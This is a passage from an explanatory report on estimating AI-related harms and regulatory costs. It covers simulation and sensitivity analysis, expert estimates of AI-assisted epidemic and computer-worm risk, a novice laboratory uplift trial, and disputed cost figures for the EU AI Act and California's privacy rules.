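The $400,000 average is uncertain too. Under the lognormal assumption, awards above $2.9 million contribute 60% of the average but make up only about 2% of awards, or about five in a sample of 202. Averaging the actual awards would avoid that assumption, but the result would still depend heavily on a few cases.

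The awards also use a different unit from the failure rate. *Statutory Damages*, by Stahl and Tashman, gives the usual range of US statutory damages as $750 to $30,000 per work infringed, with a maximum of $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. One award can cover many works, while a chatbot reply will usually copy only one. An average award of $400,000 is therefore too high for a lawsuit over one reply. It might be reasonable for a lawsuit that combined many replies, but then there would be fewer lawsuits.

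### Simulation and sensitivity analysis

An estimator can combine ranges by Monte Carlo simulation instead of using formulas. A computer draws a random value for each input from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. When the results are sorted, the 500th and 9,500th values bound the 90% range. For the chatbot with independent errors, these would be about 9 and 1,200. Simulation is most useful when the inputs are not lognormal, for example because one is a probability and can't exceed 100%. Murray and colleagues use it to combine experts' estimates of AI risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) also reports how much each input contributes to the uncertainty in the total.

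Sensitivity analysis means varying one input at a time to see how much the total changes. The table does this for the copyright estimate, using invented values in the second, fourth and fifth rows.

| Change | Annual bill |
|---|---|
| None | $14,000 |
| Failure rate is half as high | $7,000 |
| Average award is $400,000 | $180,000 |
| One in ten tricks concerns copyright | $1,400 |
| Owners discover 1 infringement in 100 | $140 |
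| Only suits that end in an award cost anything | $85 |

These changes are not equally likely, but they show that a more precise failure rate would do little to settle the total. The same is true of the chatbot, where learning the failure rate exactly would reduce the uncertainty in the total only from a factor of 12 to a factor of 9. If one of the other inputs were uncertain by a factor of 100, the total would be uncertain by a factor of about 160. Learning that input exactly would reduce this to 9, while learning the other four exactly would reduce it only to 100. If the uncertain input is how users respond to bad answers, a company should study that before paying for a better benchmark.

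Neither method can correct for an input that the estimator left out. If the simulation of the copyright bill omits the chance that the owner finds out, a million runs would give a precise range around a total that might be 100 times too high. A simulation that draws each input independently will also give a factor of 12 for the chatbot, even if the errors have a correlation of 0.5 and the correct factor is 70.

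Using the wrong model structure causes similar problems. The perchloroethylene estimates differed partly because the analysts tried two dose-response curves, a straight line and one on which risk fell faster than the dose. Simulating many values on one curve would not show the results from the other. Analysts can run a separate simulation for each structure and report both results, or weight the results by how likely each structure seems, as Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend for competing risk estimates. The weights depend on judgement, but readers can at least see and dispute them.

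Some critics doubt that any such model suits AI. Yu and colleagues cite the researcher Roel Dobbe, who argues that AI failures emerge from complex interactions between people and technology, not from separate parts failing at random. They reply that this is also true of nuclear power and aviation, where engineers use rough estimates to find the largest sources of risk and then add safety margins. The copyright calculation gives a poor estimate of the total cost, but it can be useful in the same way because it shows that the chance of discovery and the size of rare awards need more study than the failure rate.

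## Expert estimates of catastrophic misuse

People who estimate the worst kinds of AI misuse have almost no record of past cases to check their estimates against, unlike nuclear and aviation engineers, who have decades of recorded failures. There is no known case of a terrorist starting an epidemic, yet a company whose model does well on a test of dangerous biological skills has to decide how much that matters. Analysts usually rely on expert elicitation, which means asking specialists for probabilities in a structured way and combining their answers.

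Murray and colleagues at the research group SaferAI estimate the harm from AI misuse in six steps. They choose a scenario and break it into parts: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack. They estimate each part as it would be without AI. Then they pick an indicator, such as a benchmark score, and ask experts how a given score would change each estimate. Finally, they combine the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation.

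Uplift is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of succeeding, compared with the tools already available. A benchmark measures only what the model can do by itself, so experts have to guess the uplift.

### An epidemic started by one attacker

The most detailed public estimate comes from *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), from the research non-profit GovAI. It considers the risk that an individual or very small group deliberately starts an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people, and how that risk would change if future AI systems passed two tests. In the first, a controlled trial would find that AI raised the share of science graduates who could complete a defined virology task in a laboratory by 10 percentage points, from about 1% to 11%. In the second, a panel of security specialists would give a satisfactory rating to plans that graduates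 had made with AI's help.

Six experts and five "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. The table shows median estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | Yearly chance without the AI advance | Yearly chance with it | Deaths a year without it | Deaths a year with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
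| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |
| The six experts alone | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) | 5,000 (58–237,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

Righetti values each life at about $8.75 million, so his 12,000 extra deaths a year come to roughly $100 billion. Subtracting the medians in the same way gives 6,000 extra deaths, or about $50 billion, for the reviewers as a group, and 2,000 deaths, or about $18 billion, for the experts. This method is crude, but the reviewers clearly expected AI to add fewer deaths than Righetti expected.

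The estimate of 12,000 deaths a year is an average. With a 1% yearly chance, 99 years in 100 would on average pass without such an epidemic, and the other might bring a million deaths or more. The estimate also applies to a hypothetical AI system that passes both tests and has no safeguards against misuse. It would be wrong to say that AI causes 12,000 deaths a year, or that current models have raised the risk to 1%.

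### Multiplying the central values

Readers can check the result, because Righetti published his inputs. An arrow marks a value that changes if AI passes the two tests.

| Input | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could complete the laboratory task | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
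| Share who "would still be caught or stopped" | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Number per million who would try in a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

He puts the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic at 20% for every group. Adding the three groups together gives:

without the advance: (0.0030 + 0.0040 + 0.0013) attacks a year × 20% = 0.17%

with the advance: (0.006 + 0.088 + 0.027) attacks a year × 20% = 2.4%

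The first result is close to the published 0.15%, but the second is more than twice the published 1.05%. Most of that gap seems to come from a wrong label. Elsewhere in the report, nearly the same percentages appear as the share who would *succeed* outside the laboratory. That makes more sense, because Righetti argues that PhDs would find this stage easier than novices would. Treating the percentages as success rates gives 0.17% and 1.4%. The mistake doesn't show in the first result because it understates the danger from PhDs and overstates the danger from everyone else, and the two errors cancel.

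The remaining gap has two causes. First, the report's later tables use 26% for novices instead of 33%, which lowers the second result to 1.1%. The accompanying text mentions 50%, which would raise it to about 2%. Second, the published figures are medians from a simulation, but some central values in the tables are not medians. For example, Righetti estimates that 250,000 science graduates could complete the laboratory task today, with a range of 20,000 to 1 million. If that range is lognormal, the median is about 141,000. Multiplying values that lie above their medians will usually give a result above the simulated median.

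The same problem is clearer in the death totals. A 0.15% annual chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people implies 3,750 deaths a year. Righetti's figure is 2,000 because it is a median, while the 2.5 million is a mean. He calls the yearly figures "expected deaths", which should be means. If his simulated totals are roughly lognormal, their means are about four times their medians, and the AI advance would add around 50,000 deaths a year, worth more than $400 billion. That estimate depends heavily on the least certain part of the distribution.

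The laboratory trial itself accounts for only about a third of the increase. Changing only the graduates' success rate from 1% to 11% raises the yearly chance from 0.17% to about 0.6%. The rest of the rise to 1.4% comes from further assumptions: that the same AI would double the success rate of PhDs, multiply everyone else's by ten, and make novices twice as likely to try. The planning test doesn't change any number in the table. Righetti assumes that people who get past the laboratory stage with AI's help would be less capable on average than those who can do so today, and that AI's help with planning would roughly cancel this out.

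### Which inputs rest on data

Righetti rates the evidence as strong for two inputs, the number of people and the number of deaths. US agencies publish counts of degrees by subject, and historians have records of epidemics since 1600. He still had to judge how many graduates could afford the equipment, how to scale US figures up to the world, and whether a deliberate epidemic would resemble a natural one. He rates the evidence on success outside the laboratory as medium, and the evidence on laboratory skill, willingness to attack and the chance of an epidemic as weak.

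Willingness is the hardest to estimate. Righetti found about two comparable cases in 30 years, which he converts to 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year. He also guessed that such attempts might be about as common as publicly listed plots to assassinate US presidents, which gives 0.1 per million. Answers from a survey of experts and forecasters ranged from 0.01 to 100 per million, but he suspected that some people had misread the question. He settled on 0.03 per million, with a range of 0.003 to 0.3.

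Public records may miss most attempts. For the poison ricin, they imply about one incident every three years in the United States, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. If records undercounted would-be epidemic attackers by the same factor of 30, the yearly chance without the AI advance would be 4.5% instead of 0.15%. Improving biology benchmarks would not reveal such an error, though intelligence agencies may have better data.

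Righetti used even more distant comparisons to estimate the chance of success outside the laboratory. He took a lower bound of 6% from assassination plots against presidents and an upper bound of 78% from famous heists. Several reviewers pointed out that anyone who could complete the laboratory task would probably be unusually capable or persistent, so he raised his estimate for novices, a correction that Silver's forecast of Trump's nomination lacked.

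### What the reviewers had seen

The 11 reviewers read a draft explaining Righetti's estimates and reasoning before they gave their own. He advised them to spend about five hours and paid the experts $1,000 each and the superforecasters $400. They entered their ranges into an interactive version of his model, saw the resulting estimates, and could then depart from them. Afterwards they read a summary of each other's answers and could revise their own.

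This procedure helps reviewers understand the questions, but it also anchors them to Righetti's numbers, as he acknowledges. The similarity between his medians and theirs is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the 11 reviewers had made their estimates independently. The reviewers still disagreed with one another a good deal. On some inputs, one reviewer's 90% range lay entirely above another's, so at least one of them was wrong or overconfident.

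The group ranges in the table don't show this. Each runs from the median of the reviewers' low estimates to the median of their high ones, so it describes how uncertain a typical reviewer felt. If six reviewers gave a range of 0.1% to 0.2% and five gave 5% to 10%, the group's range would be 0.1% to 0.2%, which leaves out the estimates of nearly half the group.

### Hacking exercises and computer worms

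SaferAI tried to connect a benchmark to a risk more directly. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, to estimate the chance that a criminal group succeeds in creating malicious software, one stage of an attack on a large company. Experts saw five of the exercises, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each one, they estimated the group's chance of success if that exercise were the hardest an AI model could solve.

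The organisers told everyone that the chance without AI was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters. The experts' average estimate was 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest exercises. If nothing else in the scenario changed, total damage would rise by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 with the models of the time and 1.6 to 2.6 with the more capable model. These figures also assume that the criminals have got past the model's safeguards.

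Only seven experts answered every question, and the organisers excluded the answers of two participants who had misunderstood what they were estimating. Participants had 15 minutes for each exercise, including discussion, and their estimates still diverged widely. The organisers also removed one source of disagreement by giving everyone the same baseline, so an expert who thought that criminals succeed 60% of the time had no way to show it. The pilot suggests that people can do the exercise, but its percentages are too unreliable to use in a damage total.

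For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, 17 to 21 in each round, about malicious programs that spread by themselves and destroy data. Participants read an interim version of the report, then imagined a study in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop the kind of powerful tool such a worm needs. On that assumption, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage from all worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

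GovAI's own risk model put the increase at only $1 billion to $10 billion a year, but it counted just the first major worm, so the two figures don't contradict each other. For scale, NotPetya, a 2017 worm that was plausibly the most expensive cyberattack so far, cost about $10 billion. Both estimates assume that anyone can download the AI model and run it without safeguards, so they don't apply to a model that a company keeps on its own servers and monitors.

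The respondents broadly agreed on the size of the risk but disagreed about its parts, especially how willing governments are to launch such worms and how capable mid-level attackers already are. They also underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The median expert expected models to give hackers this ability in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Within months of the survey, Anthropic's Claude Mythos was far better at such work than earlier models, and Halstead and Righetti now call both dates conservative.

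### When a test falls early

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger survey on biology, which Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) describe in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They gave one estimate for the world as they expected it to be and others for 13 hypothetical AI capabilities. Unlike Righetti's reviewers, they did not see anyone else's estimate first.

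According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

If a model passes a test years earlier than an expert expected, AI may be more dangerous than the expert thought, or the test may be a poorer sign of danger. The second explanation is plausible because an expert who thinks a test is very hard will imagine that any AI able to pass it must be extremely capable in other ways too. An early pass therefore doesn't establish that the risk rose from 0.3% to 1.5%. Later in 2025 the institute asked 77 forecasters a similar question, and their median for 2028 was again 0.3%,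 although the groups and the wording differed somewhat.

The survey may be more useful for comparing safeguards. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% with protected models and compulsory screening by companies that sell synthetic genetic material. The ratio of the two estimates is probably more reliable than either one, since general pessimism about epidemics would inflate both.

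### A panel of 272 experts

Surveying more experts doesn't make up for missing evidence. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and may change their minds. The top level of the severity scale, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage such as a global collapse of democracy. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level within five years if current practices continued.

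A 10% chance on this scale doesn't imply 100,000 expected deaths (10% of a million), because an expert thinking of a $100 billion financial loss would have given the same answer. At Righetti's value per life, a million deaths are valued at almost 90 times that amount. The risks can't be combined either, because the categories overlap. An AI-assisted biological attack, for example, could count as both a weapons risk and a "dangerous capabilities" risk. Calculating an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe from 18 risks with a 10% chance each would assume that the risks are independent.

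The highest average was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval shows how precisely the study measured the panel's average opinion, not how much individual experts disagreed or how close the average is to the truth. Saeri and colleagues state in a footnote that the percentages summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies, a caveat that a press report could easily omit.

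### Can anyone estimate an unprecedented risk?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction should play no part in government decisions. An insurer can justify a probability with a reference class, a set of similar past events such as accidents among drivers in the same city. An astronomer can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with thousands of observed small impacts. Forecasters have no comparable basis for estimating the risk of extinction by AI, so they rely on judgement, and their estimates vary enormously. In a 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

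A good forecasting record doesn't show whose estimates of rare events are right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to tell with reasonable confidence which is better. The same rule heavily penalizes anyone who gives too low a probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to estimate high. They add that a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by limiting the release of AI models, owes the public a justification that people can examine, which a number from someone's intuition doesn't provide.

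Misuse models are less vulnerable to this objection than extinction forecasts, because some of their inputs have reference classes. Past epidemics and computer worms provide evidence about damage, and researchers can test laboratory skill. But the choice between two reference classes for willingness to attack changed Righetti's figure tenfold, so the total is at least that uncertain.

Halstead and Righetti argue that explicit numbers usefully supplement qualitative judgement and are better than intuition alone. In the worm survey, estimating inputs separately also exposed a dispute about governments' willingness to attack that a single total would have hidden. But experts can agree on a total because their errors cancel, or because they all read the same draft. The studies also aren't fully independent, since Righetti co-wrote both GovAI reports, the biorisk survey and the laboratory trial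 described below.

### From test scores to laboratory results

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that measured one of the quantities experts had guessed. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a series of tasks related to making a harmless virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters switched off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

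These models outperformed experts on several biology benchmarks, yet they did not noticeably help novices finish. Participants often struggled to get accurate, specific answers, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Surveys that ask people to estimate uplift may therefore overstate it.

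Nine successes are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The AI group got further on most of the intermediate steps, and a pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Multiplying all the laboratory success rates in Righetti's model by 1.4 would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 0.21%, with a range of 0.11% to 0.39% across the interval. These figures are far below the 1% in his scenario, but they apply only to the models of mid-2025, and today's are much more capable.

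Uplift also depends on the kind of task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on written and computer-based biology problems. Scale Labs, which took part in the study, reports that novices with AI consistently outscored those with only the internet, and beat trained experts on several benchmarks. Applying this study's uplift to laboratory work would probably give much too high an estimate, though it might be a fair guide for a harm that requires only a computer.

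The 77 forecasters predicted the laboratory results before they came out. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a median forecast of 12% success with the internet alone and 27% with AI. The superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, so knowing the subject well evidently didn't help people predict what beginners would do.

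Learning the true result changed the forecasters' risk estimates only slightly. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. In the first survey, the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The answers were much closer together in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had seen each other's estimates as well as the trial result, so they may have converged without becoming more accurate.

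Parry and colleagues also asked how the risk of an outbreak would change if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift only roughly doubled the estimated risk. Righetti's model gives a similar result. If his percentages are read as success rates, biology PhDs account for about 70% of the risk without the AI advance. Making everyone else five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory therefore raises the total risk by a factor of only 2.2. Multiplying the whole risk by the uplift measured in novices would overstate the increase, because it assumes that the PhDs needed the same help.

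After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Their record gives little reason to rely on those figures. Experts and forecasters have tended to expect AI to pass tests years later than it did, and they greatly overestimated how much the 2025 models would help novices in the laboratory.

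## Putting money totals on harms and on rules

Righetti's estimate of $100 billion a year for AI-assisted epidemics combines an estimate of deaths with a dollar value for each death. Putting harm in money lets readers compare it with the cost of a rule, but the conversion adds its own errors. The cost of the rule is also an estimate and can be just as far off.

### How economists price a harm

The simplest way to price a harm is to count the victim's direct loss, such as a hospital bill or the money a fraudster takes. For deaths, governments use the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount a large group of people would pay to prevent one expected death among them. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to lower their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, the value is $13.7 million, which is the US Department of Transportation's figure in 2024 prices. Economists infer such amounts mainly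 from the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs, so the figure describes how people trade money against small risks, not what a court would award a bereaved family.

Righetti valued each life at $8.75 million and reached a total of $105 billion. His total would be $164 billion if he had used $13.7 million per life. Two analysts who agree on the number of deaths can therefore publish totals that differ by more than 50%.

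Some losses are only transfers, in which one person loses what another gains. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to steal $1,000, the victim loses $1,000 and the fraudster gains it. Society loses the time and effort spent on the theft and the clean-up, plus whatever people spend on security afterwards. Many economists, however, don't count a thief's gain as a benefit, so they treat the whole $1,000 as a loss. Either choice is defensible if the estimator states it. Yu and colleagues' copyright estimate raises a similar issue, because damages that a platform pays to a copyright owner are a cost to the platform but mostly a transfer for society.

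A gross cost is everything people spend or lose. A net cost subtracts what they would have spent or lost anyway, and any gains. If a company spends $50,000 on testing an AI system under a new rule but would have spent $40,000 without the rule, the rule's net cost is $10,000. Much of the argument over published totals is about this subtraction.

### What an impact assessment has to state

California requires its agencies to complete a standard form for any rule with an economic impact above $50 million. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024) is a completed example. On the form, an agency must state why the rule is necessary, which people and businesses it affects, and all its costs and benefits. The agency must also describe its baseline (what would happen without the rule), its method and assumptions, and the alternatives it rejected.

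Most of the arithmetic behind such a form reduces to two products:

cost of a rule = businesses covered × share that will comply but don't do so already × cost per business

benefit of a rule = losses in the baseline × share of those losses that the rule prevents

Estimates of a rule's cost and of the losses it prevents have to rest on the same assumptions. If only 60% of businesses will obey, the rule costs less but also prevents a smaller share of losses. No question on California's form calls for a range, so an agency can answer each one with a single number and leave out the uncertainty.

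When nobody can estimate the benefit, an agency can use break-even analysis, which asks how much harm the rule would have to prevent to pay for itself:

break-even number = yearly cost of the rule ÷ value of each harm prevented

If each life saved is valued at $13.7 million, a safeguard that costs $10 million a year breaks even when it prevents about 0.73 deaths a year, or roughly three every four years. The US Department of Homeland Security has used this break-even method for rules against terrorism, because it can estimate what a rule costs but not how likely an attack is. The method shows whether a safeguard is worth its cost only when the break-even number is clearly plausible or clearly absurd. If experts think the safeguard would prevent between 0.1 and 10 deaths a year, a range that includes 0.73, they still have to find out more.

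### The €31 billion dispute over the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its main obligations fall on developers of "high-risk" AI systems, who must use sound training data, keep technical documentation and provide for human oversight. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021), published in July, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, part of a pro-industry US think tank.

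Mueller took his unit cost from a study that the think tank CEPS led for the Commission. The study estimated that meeting the obligations for an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop would cost about €2,800 for training data, €4,400 for documentation, €3,600 for informing users, €7,800 for human oversight and €10,700 for accuracy and robustness. The total is about €29,300, or 17% of the development cost.

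CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) replied that Mueller had probably multiplied the 17% by a high estimate of all AI investment in the EU from 2021 to 2025. If so, the €31 billion implies investment of about €182 billion. But the main obligations apply only to high-risk systems, which the CEPS study had assumed to be 10% of the total and the Commission expected to be 5% to 15%.

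CEPS also objected that the 17% applies only to a company that does none of the required work already. Most developers test their products for accuracy, with or without a law. The Commission's assessment put the added cost at €6,000 to €7,000 for a €170,000 system, or about 4%, not counting outside checks or the time users spend on human oversight. The table shows how each assumption changes the five-year total if investment is €182 billion.

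| Share of AI investment that is high-risk | Added cost of compliance | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17% | €31 billion |
| 35% | 17% | €11 billion |
| 10% | 17% | €3.1 billion |
| 10% | 4% | €0.7 billion |

The 35% comes from Mueller himself, who told Tech Monitor that sectors on the high-risk list make up as much as 35% of the European economy and called the Commission's 10% arbitrary. Even that share would reduce his total by almost two-thirds, and it is probably too high, because the law covers only particular uses within a sector. In education, for example, the law covers systems that assess students or decide who gets a place, but not a program that plans the school timetable.

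Mueller has a better case against the 10% figure. CEPS accepts that researchers could reasonably challenge it. The figure is also a share of systems, whereas the calculation needs a share of investment. If high-risk systems cost twice as much to develop as others, 10% of systems would account for 18% of investment.

None of the totals in the table includes the cost of quality management systems, the formal procedures that developers of high-risk AI must have for controlling their work. CEPS estimated that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up from scratch and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. Commission staff left this cost out because most companies that make AI systems already have such procedures, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). The staff did not estimate how many companies lack them. If 5,000 did (an invented number), those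 companies would together pay up to €3.4 billion over five years, more than the €3.1 billion for all the other obligations at a 10% share.

When the Commission argued that companies already do much of the required work, Mueller answered that this "undermines the need for the law". The Commission replied that it could not leave safety and fundamental rights to companies' good will. That is a reason to have a law, but Mueller is still right about the arithmetic, because if existing good practice lowers the cost of a rule, it also lowers the harm the rule can prevent.

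Later evidence suggests the 10% was too low. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, classified 106 AI systems of the kinds companies use. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not to be, and couldn't tell for the other 40%. The high-risk share in that group could therefore be anything from 18% to 58%, which at a 17% added cost would mean a total of €5.6 billion to €18 billion. However, the 106 systems were not a random sample, and the institute did not weight them by cost.

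Companies can't have spent €31 billion on complying with the Act's high-risk obligations by 2025, because the EU adopted the Act only in 2024 and those obligations were not due to apply before August 2026. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article from the technology industry, still has that figure in its headline. Its text cites an estimate by the trade association DIGITALEUROPE of €3.3 billion a year, or about half as much over five years. That estimate is also a forecast rather than a record of what companies have paid.

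### Projected cybercrime losses in California

In California, the benefits of a rule were the weaker number. In 2024 the state's privacy agency proposed that businesses audit their cybersecurity, assess the privacy risks of what they do with personal data, and let people opt out of some automated decisions. Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, estimated for the agency that the rules would cost businesses $3.5 billion in the first year. They put the benefits at $1.5 billion in 2027, rising to $66.3 billion in 2036. All of the quantified benefit comes from a reduction in seven kinds of cybercrime:

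$105.2 billion of reported losses in 2036 ÷ 20% × 12.6% = $66.3 billion

The 20% is the assumed share of losses that victims report, and the 12.6% is the assumed share that the rules would prevent.

The $105.2 billion comes from extending past growth in losses that Californians reported to the FBI. Reported losses from corporate data breaches rose 529% from 2016 to 2023, to about 6.3 times their 2016 level. Behnke and colleagues divided 529% by eight years to get 66% a year, then compounded that rate. But compounding 66% a year over the seven years from 2016 to 2023 would have produced a 35-fold rise. The annual rate that matches the data is 30%. By 2036, losses from data breaches would be about 730 times their 2023 level at 66% a year and about 30 times at 30% a year.

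Genest and Williams (2024), consultants who reviewed the assessment at the request of the California Chamber of Commerce, a business group, found this error. In *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, they corrected the growth rates and put reported losses in 2036 at $9.2 billion, less than a tenth of the original figure. If the 20% and 12.6% are right, the benefit that year would be $5.8 billion. (Their memo gives $6.7 billion, which doesn't follow from its own inputs.) Even the corrected baseline assumes that businesses would let their losses grow for 13 years without spending more on security.

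The other two inputs are also weak. The 20% comes from an FBI finding about victims of one ransomware gang, and ransomware made up only about 1% of the losses in 2023. It is also a share of victims rather than of losses, and people who lose a lot are probably more likely to report it. If victims who reported lost four times as much on average as those who didn't, half of the money would already be in the FBI's figures, and the estimator should multiply reported losses by two instead of five.

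The 12.6% comes from an IBM survey of data breaches. Breaches at organisations that complied poorly with security laws cost $5.05 million on average, $560,000 more than the overall average. A company that improved from poor to average compliance would save 11% ($560,000 of $5.05 million), and one that already complied might save nothing. The survey also compared costs at organisations that may differ in many other ways, and it didn't test whether audits prevent breaches. Genest and Williams point out that one study in the assessment's bibliography found no evidence that strong auditing led to fewer successful attacks.

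The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Initial Statement of Reasons* calls the first-year benefit of $1.5 billion "conservatively estimated". The agency could defend that description by pointing out that it put no money value on privacy, transparency or protection from discrimination. But a total that leaves out real benefits can still be far too high for the ones it includes.

Genest and Williams also argued that the assessment understated costs because it left out companies based in other states, non-wage compensation such as health insurance, and the ongoing work of handling opt-outs. They then took a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could raise world output by 7%, applied it to California to get $400 billion a year, and warned that stifling even a small fraction of AI use could cost tens of billions. This part of their argument is no better founded than the 12.6% figure, because they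 offered no evidence of how much the rules would slow AI use.

Official review didn't catch the growth error. In its letter, the California Department of Finance (2024) wrote that it "generally concurs with the methodology", with some exceptions. Its economist noticed that the tax revenue percentages implied a state budget of about $2 trillion, roughly ten times too large, and asked why the rules would raise statewide investment by nearly 36%. The department did not question the projected cybercrime losses, although the savings from reducing those losses were driving the rise in investment.

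The California Privacy Protection Agency later narrowed the rules and revised its totals. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, estimated ten-year costs fell from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion, while estimated benefits rose from $186 billion to $282 billion. The benefit in the tenth year rose from $66.3 billion to $111 billion. The agency attributes the increase to benefits continuing to grow once the rules are fully in force. Most of the increase seems to come from moving the ten-year period one year later. At the growth rates in the original assessment, that shift alone would raise the final year's benefit to about $103 billion, so the agency apparently kept those rates.

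Part of the cut in costs came from a change of baseline. The agency reasoned that existing law already requires reasonable security, so every business should already be using a recognised framework, which makes an audit quicker. It did not lower the benefits to match. Genest and Williams had objected to the same mismatch in the first version, which treated much of the risk-assessment work as already required by law but still counted large savings from it.

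The $282 billion in savings comes entirely from the cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, so it also doesn't measure the value of regulating AI. The rules on automated decisions account for $448 million of the costs, and the agency quantified no benefit from them.

Break-even analysis would have served the agency better. The final rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *Getting Ready for California's New Cybersecurity Audit Requirements* (2026). They cost about $480 million a year on average. If reported losses stayed at $2.4 billion a year, the assessment's figure for 2027, the rules would pay for themselves by preventing 20% of them. If victims report only a fifth of their losses, the rules would need to prevent only 4% of the true total. The growth error had probably doubled the 2027 figure, and correcting it would double both percentages, while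 further growth in cybercrime would lower them. So the rules may well be worth their cost, but that depends on whether audits prevent a few per cent of losses or none, which researchers could study.

### What cybercrime costs today

Dividing the $105.2 billion by 20% implies that seven kinds of cybercrime would cost California $526 billion in 2036. That is more than the central estimate of what all cybercrime now costs the world. *Global Cybercrime Damages*, a GovAI report (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), estimates that cost at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That estimate includes about $200 billion that individuals lose directly, about $200 billion that businesses lose or spend on attacks and their aftermath, and about $100 billion for defence.

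Lukosiute and colleagues compared 27 estimates and found that published totals range from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. Seven came directly from their sources, and the GovAI team derived the other 20 from published data. The totals differ partly because they count different things. Some cover only hacking, others include online fraud, and some add lost business or stolen trade secrets, which the $500 billion figure leaves out. Security companies also have a commercial reason to publish large numbers. One of them, eSentire, gives $9.5 trillion for 2024 without a published method.

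Even a simple calculation from official data leaves a wide range. Victims reported $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024. Lukosiute and colleagues scale this up for unreported crime and for the size of the world economy relative to that of the United States:

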